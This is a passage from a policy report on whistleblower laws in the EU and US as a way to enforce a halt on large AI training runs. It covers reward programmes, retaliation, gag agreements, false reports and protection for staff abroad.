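The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and job applicants. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which could matter when both members of a couple work in AI. Since August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025 where people can report breaches of that law anonymously. However, the AI Act does not forbid large training runs. An employee could report that a company had failed to notify the Commission of a run above 10^25 FLOP, but to protect people who report a breach of a halt, the EU would have to add the halt to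 the AI Act or to the directive's list of covered laws. The directive also does not require governments to pay whistleblowers rewards.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law in building or deploying AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial, specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would therefore apply to reports of a breach of a halt that Congress had put into law, and perhaps of a dangerous training run before then. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right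 On Its First Try*.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay rewards only for reports of export-control violations, so it would cover smuggled chips but not a forbidden training run on chips that the company had bought legally. It passed the Senate without opposition in May 2026 and was going to the House, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) reports that a House committee had already approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1. Rahman recommends a parallel reward programme for reports of unauthorised training.

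| Law | Breach of a halt | Contractor | Employee of a foreign subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law and SB 53 (in force) | Yes, once the halt is law | No | Only with a contract under Californian law |
| EU directive and AI Act (in force) | Only if the EU adds the halt | Yes | Can report; protection outside the EU doubtful |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, once the halt is federal law | Yes | Probably not |
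| Stop Stealing our Chips Act (passed Senate) | Only if it involves an export violation | Can earn a reward; protection unclear | Can earn a reward; protection doubtful |

The chips act would be too slow for a halt. The Senate text, in Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), gives officials 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and begin an investigation. A thousand H100s could finish a run at the MIRI ceiling in about half that time. The act also bars most rewards for compliance officers and internal auditors, who are among the most likely to find a forbidden run. One exception lets them claim a reward 120 days after raising the matter inside the company, enough time for the same chips to complete four such runs. A halt law would need officials who could assess an urgent tip within a day or two, and it should let compliance staff go to them immediately.

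### Retaliation and agreements to keep quiet

Laws against retaliation often fail to prevent it. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of her objections.

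California makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win by shifting the burden of proof to the employer, but the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though a lawsuit may cost it more. Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, employees who win would get their jobs back, double their lost pay and their legal costs. AI staff may lose more in shares than in pay, so a halt law should also compensate them for lost shares. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, proposes adding civil penalties to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, including one for companies that increases with the size of their worldwide business. It would also protect people who refuse an order that they reasonably believe to be illegal. Under a halt, an engineer could then refuse to start a forbidden run without having to report it first.

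Anonymity avoids some of this harm if the report contains no details that only one person could have known. Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees meet inspectors regularly and in private, for the same length of time, so that the company cannot tell who said something important. Scher suggests asking at least five employees from different divisions to sign periodic statements that no forbidden research is taking place. A dishonest company could still get five signatures, but it would have to let each signer in on the secret or trick them into signing.

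Companies can also try to buy silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bars the largest developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities (statute text in Counsel Stack). The SEC has a similar rule and enforces it even when nobody has tried to report. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that could have discouraged staff from coming forward. A halt law could copy that approach, since a regulator can read a company's standard contracts without waiting for a whistleblower.

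### False reports and trade secrets

Rewards give people a reason to invent or exaggerate violations, and a false report could stop a lawful project or let a company harass a competitor. Under the chips act, informants must swear to their information under penalty of perjury before they can receive an award, people who knowingly lie lose their protection against retaliation, and officials can ban someone who repeatedly sends in reports that are not credible. Because the reward is a share of a fine, an accusation that investigators cannot confirm earns nothing. Honest mistakes will still be common, since many employees see only part of a project. Officials could begin by checking a job's records or chip count, which would clear most innocent companies without interrupting their work.

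A whistleblower might also reveal how a company trains its models, or give a model to an outsider. Baker and colleagues propose that companies and inspectors agree in advance on what employees may disclose. An employee could describe a violation and tell inspectors where to look, but could not copy code or models. Under the MIRI draft, some inspectors would be foreign, so companies would probably prefer their staff to report to a domestic regulator first. Employees would need another channel in case that regulator ignored the report.

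### Staff in other countries

Employees of a foreign subsidiary may know the most about an offshore run but have the least protection if they report it. Meng-Lin Liu, a Taiwanese compliance officer at the Chinese subsidiary of the German company Siemens, lost his job after raising concerns about corrupt payments. He sued in the United States, but in 2014 a federal appeals court held that the anti-retaliation rules behind the SEC's whistleblower programme did not apply abroad. That September the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million to an informant living in another country, so American law could reward a foreign whistleblower without protecting that person's job.

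Likewise, the chips act expressly lets non-citizens earn rewards but does not clearly extend its retaliation rules to employers overseas. A halt law could make a parent company pay for retaliation by any subsidiary it controlled, and a court in the parent's home country could enforce this. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This might persuade an engineer to report from a non-participating country, where the run may be legal and the employer could treat the report as a theft of trade secrets.
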